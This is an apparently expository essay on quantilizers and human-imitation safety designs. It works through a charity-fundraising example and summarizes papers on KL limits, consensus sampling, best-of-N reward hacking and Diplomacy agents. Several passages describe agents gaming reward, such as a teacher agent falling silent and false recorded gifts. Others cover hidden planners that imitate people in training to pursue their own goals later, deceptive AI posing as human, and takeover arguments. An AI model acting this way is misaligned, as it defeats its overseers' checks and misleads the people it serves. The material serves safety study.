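The cost bound limits the agent's expected cost relative to that of the distribution it samples from. In the combined design, that distribution is the agent's prediction of what people would do, so even designers who trust human fundraisers need a reason to trust the prediction.

Write γ(a) for how often people really choose action a, and γ̂(a) for how often the human model expects them to. Quantilizing keeps P(a) at or below γ̂(a)/q. Compared with real people, the probability ratio can therefore be as high as

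P(a)/γ(a) ≤ (1/q) × γ̂(a)/γ(a)

The last factor is the model's overestimate of the action, and Taylor's theorem does not limit it.

So far, the charity's human model has assigned fraud a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose real fundraisers commit fraud only once in 10 million cases, so the model overestimates the rate a thousandfold. Each fraud still does $1 million of harm.

| Who chooses the plan | Chance of fraud | Expected hidden cost per plan |
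|---|---|---|
| A human fundraiser | 0.00001% | $0.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01, accurate model | 0.001% | $10 |
| Imitation, mistaken model | 0.01% | $100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01, mistaken model | 1% | $10,000 |

An imitator with the same mistaken model would choose fraud in only one plan in 10,000, but selection raises that rate to one in a hundred. Underestimates don't weaken the bound. Underestimating how likely a person is to commit fraud makes the agent safer, and underestimating how likely they are to try a good idea only costs the charity money.

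### Why a good predictor can make this error

Developers usually train a predictor by rewarding it for giving high probability to what people actually did. Its average shortfall from a perfect forecast is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(γ‖γ̂) = Σ γ(a) log₂[γ(a)/γ̂(a)]

Each term is weighted by how often people choose the action, so an error about something they almost never do hardly affects the total. Overestimating fraud a thousandfold adds about 0.00014 bits per plan to the charity model's prediction error. A 2,000-character letter contains about 2,000 bits, at roughly one bit per character, so nobody would notice the difference in an overall accuracy score.

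Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An agent and people can both be as close to the model as you like by this measure, while the agent is infinitely far from people. In their example, people never take a certain action, the model gives it a tiny probability, and the agent copies the model.

Errors behave better if we measure them by the largest probability ratio. The logarithms of the ratios then add up:

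D∞(P‖γ) ≤ D∞(P‖γ̂) + D∞(γ̂‖γ)

A bound on the last term would preserve a useful guarantee for the quantilizer. Ordinary training bounds a different quantity, an average over what people do.

The designers could try to test the fraud rate directly. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 real plans would have only a 5% chance of containing no fraud, so finding none would be fair evidence against the model's forecast. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million plans. The designers would also have to know to look for fraud, but the cost bound was attractive because it didn't require a list of harms. And the test would cover only situations like those in the records.

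### Simple behavior that nobody has shown

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect the most serious errors in new situations. They study an ideal learner called a Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computer program that might describe how people act, gives shorter programs more weight, and then shifts weight toward the programs that best predict the record of human behavior.

One might expect such a careful learner to rule out behavior that no person has ever shown. It can't, for the following reason.

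1. Take any program ν that describes fundraisers and fits the record.
2. Choose an event E that has never happened but is simple to describe, such as the charity's first donation of more than a billion dollars.
3. Write a second program ν′ that agrees with ν until E happens, and from then on takes whatever actions achieve a nearly maximal score.
4. The second program is longer by at most some number of bits Δ, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
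5. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted the record equally well. No amount of past data has changed their relative weight.

When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to an abrupt switch from human behavior to near-maximizing behavior. By the theorem, an agent can achieve a nearly maximal score while its lifetime KL divergence from the imitator stays at about Δ bits, however safe the people in the record were.

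The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the proxy utility, and a program that just adds up rewards is extremely short. The third term is the length needed to specify the target score v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Behavior that people would find bizarre can thus be cheap to describe, since "do whatever scores highest" is a short instruction.

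More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the data doesn't cover. An adult encounters fewer simple new events in a month than a baby does, but still encounters some. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car developers, who keep finding new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

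Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and a brain-like agent's world model would not weight hypotheses by program length, so the theorem does not apply directly to such a model. But the reasoning behind the fifth step applies more widely. Two hypotheses about fundraisers can give the same predictions for every case so far but different ones for a fundraiser with a hundred copies of herself, and records of ordinary fundraisers can't show which is right. A model that confidently ruled out one hypothesis would be relying on its built-in assumptions.

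### A cap on the ratio is stricter than a KL limit

The theorem concerns agents with a limit on KL divergence, a common safeguard in training language models. That limit applies to the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the agent's own behavior. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every action, which gives much more protection at the same number of bits.

Suppose the imitator gives the switch a probability of exactly 2^−Δ. An agent with a KL limit of 6.6 bits can use all 6.6 bits to make the switch more likely. A quantilizer that makes one choice with q = 0.01 also uses 6.6 bits of selection, but it can multiply the switch's probability by at most 100.

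| Δ | Imitator's probability of the switch | Highest probability under a KL limit of 6.6 bits | Highest probability under a quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 38% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 18% | 1 in 11 billion |

So the theorem is a much bigger problem for a KL-limited agent than for a quantilizer. A quantilizer becomes certain to switch only if q is as small as 2^−Δ. With 40 extra bits and moderate selection, the risk from a single choice is negligible.

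But the cap does not restore the original guarantee. If people would never make the switch, their probability of making it is zero, and any positive probability exceeds every multiple of that. The theorem also gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability, and nobody knows what Δ would be for a real model of people. Every simple new event is another chance for the switch to happen, and the cap loosens if the agent quantilizes separately at each decision.

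A single unlucky draw could also have lasting effects if the agent treats its own past actions as part of the person's history when it makes the next forecast. One action that only the switched program predicted would shift most of the weight to that program. The human model would then assign high probability to the actions that program predicts next, so the agent could keep taking them without further unlikely draws.

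### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played a student in a conversation, and they trained an agent to play the teacher. A second program measured how positive the sentiment of the student's replies was, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's predictions of a teacher by a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

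The agents learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not produce silence every time but made it considerably more frequent. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

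Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and picked Mixtral's original teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

An allowance of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something the model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations would show a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who had just said, for example, that they hadn't wanted to be a bother. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates a simple behavior that people hardly ever show. A quantilizer that sampled whole conversations with q = 0.01 would magnify the error much less. Even if conversations with a silent teacher had a probability of 1 in 22,000 and all scored in the top 1%, they would make up only about 1 in 220 of the conversations it produced.

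The experiment is a modest test of the theory. The researchers acknowledge that the model and the training were too weak to show the full predicted failure. Silence was simple, but not because it was the best way to earn reward, so the experiment did not test whether maximizing is itself a simple behavior. It does show that optimizing for a score can lead to behavior that a predictor has failed to exclude.

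A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared this to the small, carefully chosen changes that fool image classifiers, and wondered whether it would help to check that a conversation looks normal in summary as well as word by word. For example, a summary reading "the teacher ignores the student" would stand out. Nobody in the discussion had tried the idea.

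### Could an imitator of people be dangerous by itself?

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), also defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans might cause human extinction. They argue that an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept extinction. Training, they add, pushes an imitator toward imitating people well.

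This argument is strongest when the imitator is in a position people have been in. Nobody knows what a person would do with far greater power than anyone has had, so we can't tell from the records what a faithful imitation would do with it. Selection adds a second difficulty, which is clearest in the reply to an argument by the AI researcher David Krueger.

Krueger suggested that "accomplish this task optimally" may be a simpler description than "accomplish it as a human would". An imitator might therefore learn to act optimally and seize control to finish the task. Cohen and Hutter answer that even painstaking human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure a task gets done. An imitator's model also has to fit all of its data, and a theory in which people act normally in most situations but optimize perfectly in a few would be "curiously cumbersome".

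The program ν′ in the theorem is such a cumbersome theory, with a penalty of Δ bits. The two papers are consistent because they consider different uses of the theory. An imitator that gives it a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never act on it, which is enough for Cohen and Hutter's argument. An agent that selects by score, however, favors the actions the theory predicts because they score so well. Cohen and Hutter's reply still works for a quantilizer if the theory's probability is far below q, but "cumbersome" doesn't specify a probability, so a designer can't tell from it which values of q are safe.

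Two of the other arguments are especially relevant to a brain-like agent because they concern planning inside the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that predicting people very well requires deciding what to pay attention to and what to think about. The part of the predictor that made those decisions would be pursuing accuracy, and might conclude that it could predict best by taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation around it. The simplest explanation of its experience would not include any effect on the outside world, so the part would have no reason to consider such effects.

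That reply suits a separate program that only predicts keystrokes much better than it suits a brain-like agent. A brain-like agent uses learned value to choose both its thoughts and its outward actions. It also has a lifetime of evidence that its choices affect the world, so it would not have to discover a hidden connection between thinking and acting.

The other argument, prompted by a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner hidden in the network could imitate people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a planner could contribute only by approving the output of whatever part did the imitating. Approving takes no skill, so they argue that further training should replace the planner with something more useful. They are less confident in this reply than in those that don't depend on a network's design.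 The reply becomes more complicated if the planner and the imitator share parts of the network, as they might in a brain-like agent that uses one world model for everything.

Selection would also make a hidden planner's task easier. To influence an imitator, the planner would have to control the one plan the imitator drew. If a quantilizer draws 1,000 plans and picks at random from the best ten, the planner needs to insert only one plan that ranks among those ten to have a 10% chance of success. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a more exotic version, in which the best explanation of the data is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it and will insert errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a theory without the beings would be simpler. That makes such errors improbable, but with 1,000 draws it again matters how improbable they are.

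Other replies hold up better under selection. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that takes itself for a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover of the story's world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one. Choosing the best of a hundred such stories wouldn't make much difference. They make a similar distinction in reply to the worry that simulating human planning requires an ability to plan. Human planning is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and a simulated plan has no effect unless something carries it out. A quantilizer does carry out the plan it selects, but if the selection is moderate, that plan is still one a person might make.

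These replies apply only to the imitator, not to the agent that contains it. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. A brain-like agent is one of these agents unless its design prevents it from acting on plans that come from outside the human model.

### Sampling an AI that poses as a person

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests that the model might "role-play a deceptive AI" that is pretending to be a good and very capable biologist. This can happen without any fault in the model, as long as it treats such an AI as a possible author of the text it was asked to predict.

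Asking for results beyond what people achieve makes the human model more likely to imitate a deceptive AI, and selecting by score raises the risk further. Suppose one draw in a million imitates a deceptive AI, and such plans always score in the top 0.01%. Quantilizing with q = 0.01 raises the chance of choosing one to 1 in 10,000, and q = 0.0001 raises it to 1 in 100.

A brain-like agent that learns from observation may have trouble keeping AI behavior out of its human model. If charities already use AI to write their appeals, the agent's model of what a fundraiser would send includes those letters. Kosoy's shared keyboard gives some protection, but if a user copied out an AI's suggestions, its predictor would still learn them as human behavior.

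### Harm that real people do

Even a perfect model of human behavior includes the harmful things people do. If 5% of real fundraising letters exaggerate how much a donation will achieve, and these raise more money than any honest letter, then the top 1% of letters by money raised all exaggerate. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that models people perfectly will therefore exaggerate every time.

Exaggeration becomes 20 times as common as it is among people, which the cost bound allows because its limit is 100 times. When people write the score, they tend to penalize their common mistakes, but this protects only against conduct they regard as a mistake. They may tolerate mild exaggeration or not notice that they are doing it.

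Cohen, Bengio and colleagues need to trust the people being imitated only to avoid the particular bad outcomes that the designers want to prevent. It is easier to believe that a group of fundraisers will never seize control of a country than that they will never mislead a donor. Inherited harm is therefore a serious objection to using the design to ensure ordinary honesty, but a weaker one to using it to prevent very rare disasters, for which the accuracy of the forecast matters more.

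### Asking the person when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one remedy, an imitator that keeps several models of the person's behavior and asks her what to do when their predictions disagree.

At each step, the imitator ranks its theories by how well they explain the record. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a chosen fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining theory assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

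Suppose three theories of the charity's fundraisers remain, and they put fraud at 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The imitator uses 1 in 10 million. Write γ_α(a) for this cautious forecast. If the true description of the fundraisers is among the three, the forecast can't be higher than the true rate for any action, and the original bound returns:

P(a) ≤ γ_α(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a KL limit, and the same step works for a quantilizer. The agent must count each decision to ask as one of its draws. If it discards those decisions and scales up the remaining probabilities, it loses part of the protection.

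Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight it had at the start. They also prove that the questions become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

One experiment tested the method on an invented travel agency, where an assistant recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the assistant's behavior. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it queried the assistant an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

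The toy example gives encouraging results on how often the imitator needs help, but the theorem's guarantee is much weaker. With the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the formula's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 32,768 steps, that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the bound isn't useful for a run of that length.

The assumption that one of the theories is exactly true is harder to accept. It held in the example because the researchers built the assistant that way. They concede that it is often infeasible for a real person, and they offer no general method for choosing α. The full procedure is also intractable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the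 relevant theories. A brain-like agent would normally have only one world model, so somebody would have to add the alternatives.

Caution also removes some of the actions that make selection worthwhile. Some theories of a person would predict an original idea and others wouldn't, so the minimum will often exclude it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that their approach may limit superhuman intelligence, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

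*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design that avoids forecasting the person. The agent is a maximizer that treats a very large negative reward as possible, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it expects little gain from an unfamiliar scheme and sees a risk of large loss. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

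Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, almost all of the time. They also prove that the maximizing part won't be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event. An imitator's forecast can go wrong when a simple event is new, but in this design such an event is a reason to hand control to a mentor. The design again relies on an ideal learner that nobody can run. It also needs the mentor to be available, so it loses the main attraction of the combined design, which was that the agent's own model of people could replace them.

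### Sampling where several models agree

If a single human model may be faulty, designers could train several and use only what they agree on. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a procedure that doesn't require knowing which models are safe. It needs k models that can produce samples and compute the probability of any output, and it assumes that at least s of them are safe.

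1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, try again. After R failures, give no answer.

The chance of a harmful output is then at most R times its average chance under the s safest models. Like Taylor's bound, this holds for any definition of harm. The two limits multiply, so a quantilizer that draws its plans this way, and counts a failure to answer as a draw, has an expected hidden cost of at most R/q times the average for the s safest models.

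Suppose two of three human models correctly give fraud a probability of 1 in 10 million, while the third gives it 1 in 10,000. With s = 2 and R = 10, each draw has at most a 1 in a million chance of being fraudulent. Quantilizing with q = 0.01 raises this limit to 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a quantilizer that used only the third model.

As a sanity check, Kalai and colleagues tested the procedure on an image model. Two sources generated ordinary pictures from 30 prompts, while a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never gave one. It gave no answer 37% of the time with R = 1, but always gave one with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful pictures could still be as high as 12%. The harmful source was also easy to catch, because it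 assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture and zero to every other.

The method requires enough overlap between the safe models' distributions. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for R = 10. For long texts the overlap can be tiny, since two good models of the same fundraiser may assign very different probabilities to any particular letter. The method therefore suits short answers, such as a choice among five campaigns, better than full drafts.

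Agreement also protects only against errors that the models don't share. A fault in one model's training, or a hidden planner in one network, would probably show up as a disagreement. But three models trained on the same records would all lack data on a fundraiser with a hundred copies of herself, and all three might overestimate the probability of the same simple but inhuman response.

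## How much selection is safe and useful? Evidence from experiments

Even with an accurate human model, a designer would have to choose q. The theory could guide that choice if the designer knew the average hidden harm of human behavior, but for most tasks nobody knows that figure. Experiments can show more directly how much an agent can select before its real results get worse. The agents in these experiments were game players, language models and simulated controllers. None were brain-like, so each result is stronger evidence the more closely the system tested resembles the proposed one.

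### Two direct tests of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The paper's quantilizer first explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays in the one it picks.

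Suppose b of the n states give false readings, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and good states are common enough that at most a fraction δ of states truly pay less than δ. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ(1 − b / ((1 − δ)n))

If b of n states give false reward readings, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(b/n), which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √(b/n))². If one state in 1,000 gives a false reading, the guarantee is about 0.94. An ordinary reward maximizer might get almost nothing here, because the highest reading may be false.

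The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were also one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The experiment compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

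| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning settled on the false tile and stayed there. The quantilizer did better in every case, but its results varied greatly between runs because each run depended on a single random choice of tile.

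The experiment is less informative about how strict the selection should be. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and keep the same others, so by the agent's definition they should give the same result. Choosing among those tiles with equal probability would yield 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goal tiles. The last two rows are fairly close to these values, but two of the figures in the first row are far below them, and chance can't explain the gap.

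The setup also has little in common with the proposal. The threshold δ applies to the score, whereas q is a share of probability, and the agent samples evenly from all tiles instead of from human behavior. Sampling evenly is safe on a grid with one bad tile but wouldn't be safe across everything a capable agent could do.

Carey's three experiments came closer, because the base distribution was people playing games.

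| Task | Recorded human runs | Proxy utility | Real aim | What an optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

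Carey ranked the human runs by proxy utility, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate those runs. The plotted results use q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers achieved better real results than the optimizers, which gamed the proxy in all three tasks.

In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than a network that imitated every run, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the optimizers in every task, but for imitation only in Hopper. Video Pinball was the only task where the theorem gave a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only count against a player.

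Selection probably helped in Hopper because people who leaned forward also tended to hop better, so the runs with the highest proxy utility were better. Selection helps little when proxy utility doesn't separate good from bad among the things people already do.

Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. Keeping 1% of the runs left only about 38 training examples in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, whereas a brain-like agent could draw as many new samples as it had time for. The Hopper networks also moved each joint by the average of their predictions instead of sampling a movement, so the cost bound doesn't cover the agent that produced the best result.

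Later experiments have mostly tested relatives of the quantilizer, especially best-of-N sampling.

### How quality changes as N grows

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a faulty score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The paper includes a small example, which can be worked out exactly, of a model with five possible outputs.

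| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly accurate for the three common outputs and very inaccurate for the two rare ones. If one draw has probability F of scoring no higher than a given output, the best of N draws has probability F^N of scoring no higher. The averages below follow from this formula. The results for a quantilizer with q = 1/N are calculated from the same five outputs.

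| N | Average score, best-of-N | True quality, best-of-N | True quality, quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Best-of-N sampling gives its best results at N = 8, and by N = 100 it does worse than taking the model's first output. The quantilizer does best at q = 0.2, where it discards the two most common outputs, which also have the lowest scores. As selection gets stronger, its results start to decline sooner than those of best-of-N. The score rises steadily with both methods, so a designer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

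In a second version, Wahi puts the error on output a, which is worthless but scores 0.90. Even a little selection is then harmful. Best-of-two has a true quality of 0.18, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 or less always chooses a. As with the charity whose fundraisers often exaggerate, no amount of selection helps if the score favors a common fault.

Experiments on language models don't establish a single safe N either. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose results Wahi summarizes, found that as N increases, quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors in the scores relate to the outputs. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no damage, since the ranking stays the same. They propose tuning the amount of selection against an independent measure of quality. The charity might audit a sample of campaigns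 and use the results to choose N, but this would require collecting information that the original quantilizer was meant to do without.

An advantage of selection over training and prompting is that it can only return something the original model produced. Training can make a behavior common that was too rare to turn up in any practical number of draws, and a prompt can introduce the same mistake into every later answer. Wahi describes a prompt revision that raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A brain-like agent keeps learning from reward, so even if it quantilized its plans, it could also learn to prefer false successes, as a model does in training.

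### Selection behind a safety filter

Rejecting every plan that looks harmful might let a designer select more strictly. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A filter called Llama Guard rejected the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the chosen answer was really safe.

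With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256, while with the Skywork reward model it fell to 6.8%. The answers, filter and safety labels were the same for both, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, no safe answer was left to choose in 1.6% of cases. An unsafe answer outscored every safe one in a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

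These increases are much smaller than the best-of-N bound allows. In the worst case, where the scorer always prefers an unsafe answer, the 9.1% rate could reach 100% by N = 11. Beaver preferred unsafe answers only somewhat too often. However, the separate classifier can make mistakes, and 256 draws may be too few to show what happens with much stricter selection.

Wachi and colleagues show that, for large N, the outcome depends on the highest scores among the safe and unsafe answers that pass the filter. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every possible safe answer. Best-of-N sampling then picks one of them 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. In a simulated example, about one in 40 of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe, but their scores were five times as noisy as those of the safe answers. The rate of unsafe choices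 rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, although the filter classified 99% of the candidates correctly.

Their proposed correction is close to a modern quantilizer. It multiplies the probability of each answer that passes the filter by an amount that depends on how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Scores outside a fixed range count as the nearest end of the range. If R is the width of that range and β sets how strongly the method resists concentrating on a few answers, their formula implies that

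P(a)/γ(a) ≤ 1 + R/β

where γ is the distribution of answers that pass the filter. With R = 4 and β = 1, no answer becomes more than five times as likely, however many candidates the system draws. The cost bound therefore applies to the ideal version of the method, with 1 + R/β in place of 1/q.

In the experiments with Beaver, the correction kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random choice among the accepted answers. With Skywork, the unsafe rate was 8.7% with the correction and 6.8% when taking the top answer. Skywork tended to score safe answers higher, and the correction limited how much that score could influence the choice. A cap that protects against a bad score also loses some of the benefit of a good one, and the designer usually doesn't know in advance which kind the agent has.

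Like the proposal, the pipeline samples from a learned model of text and ranks the samples by a learned score. But it does not start from a trusted base distribution, as the proposal does, because its model still answers hostile prompts unsafely 9.1% of the time after filtering.

### Why a KL penalty is weaker than a cap on the ratio

Developers of language models rarely use either best-of-N sampling or a cap as their main safeguard in training. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model:

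E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖γ)

Like the KL limit discussed earlier, this penalty still lets a few rare actions become enormously more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. It shows that some agents can then earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence, yet be no more useful than the model they started from.

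In the charity example, suppose the proxy utility is the income recorded in the database. Suppose also that fundraisers occasionally make typing errors that record gifts nobody gave, and that an error 1,000 times as large is a million times as rare. An agent with a KL penalty could imitate fundraisers nearly all the time but make one of these errors slightly more often than they do.

| False gift | How often people record it | How often the agent records it | Income this adds to the average score | KL divergence | Most it could add with a ratio cap of 100 |
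|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10¹² plans | 1 in 10,000 plans | $100,000 | 0.0025 bits | 10 cents |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ plans | 1 in 1 million plans | $1 million | 0.00004 bits | 0.01 cents |

Going from the first row to the second raises the score tenfold and reduces the penalty, and the agent could keep doing this indefinitely. So no value of β makes the penalty large enough to prevent it. The charity receives no extra money, because the agent does just what a fundraiser would, apart from the false entries. With a cap of 100, each error contributes at most 100 times what it contributes to the human average, which is almost nothing.

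Wachi and colleagues base their correction on a third measure, the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Suppose people do something harmful once in 10,000 times, and the limit on each measure is set to the value that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would reach. An agent could then do the harmful thing 57% of the time under a KL limit, 10% under a χ² limit and 1% under a ratio cap.

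But Kwa and his coauthors also proved that when errors have light tails, meaning very large errors are vanishingly rare, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true utility as high as one likes. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so a KL penalty may be adequate for those models. They warn that later sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

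Heavy-tailed errors would also make a quantilizer less useful, though the cap would still limit the harm. If the top 1% of recorded incomes were all typing errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise no more real money than an imitator.

### Planning near a human model in Diplomacy

The closest working example of an agent that anchors its search to a model of human behavior comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them simultaneously. Nobody can win without some cooperation. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to judge one another's intentions from their moves.

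An agent that learns only by playing against copies of itself may adopt conventions that people don't share, which makes it a poor partner for them. An agent that only imitates people copies their blunders. Jacob, Wu and colleagues, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), combined the two approaches. They trained a network to imitate human players and then searched for moves with a high expected score, subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the network's predictions. For a single decision with fixed scores, the best policy under such a penalty is

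P(a) ∝ γ(a) · e^(U(a)/λ)

where γ(a) is the human model's probability for a move, U(a) is the move's expected score and λ is the weight of the penalty. A large λ gives imitation, and a λ near zero gives a maximizer.

Suppose the model predicts that people choose an ordinary move 60% of the time, a better one 5% and a poor one 35%, and that the moves have expected scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. The agent plays the better move 16% of the time with λ = 0.05 and 92% of the time with λ = 0.01. A move that people never make keeps a probability of zero.

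In chess and Go, this kind of search played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better. People plan ahead too, so an agent that searches a little may play more like a good player than an agent that only copies typical moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) by allowing different values of λ and using the search to train the agent through self-play. They entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third under a rating system like the one used in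 chess.

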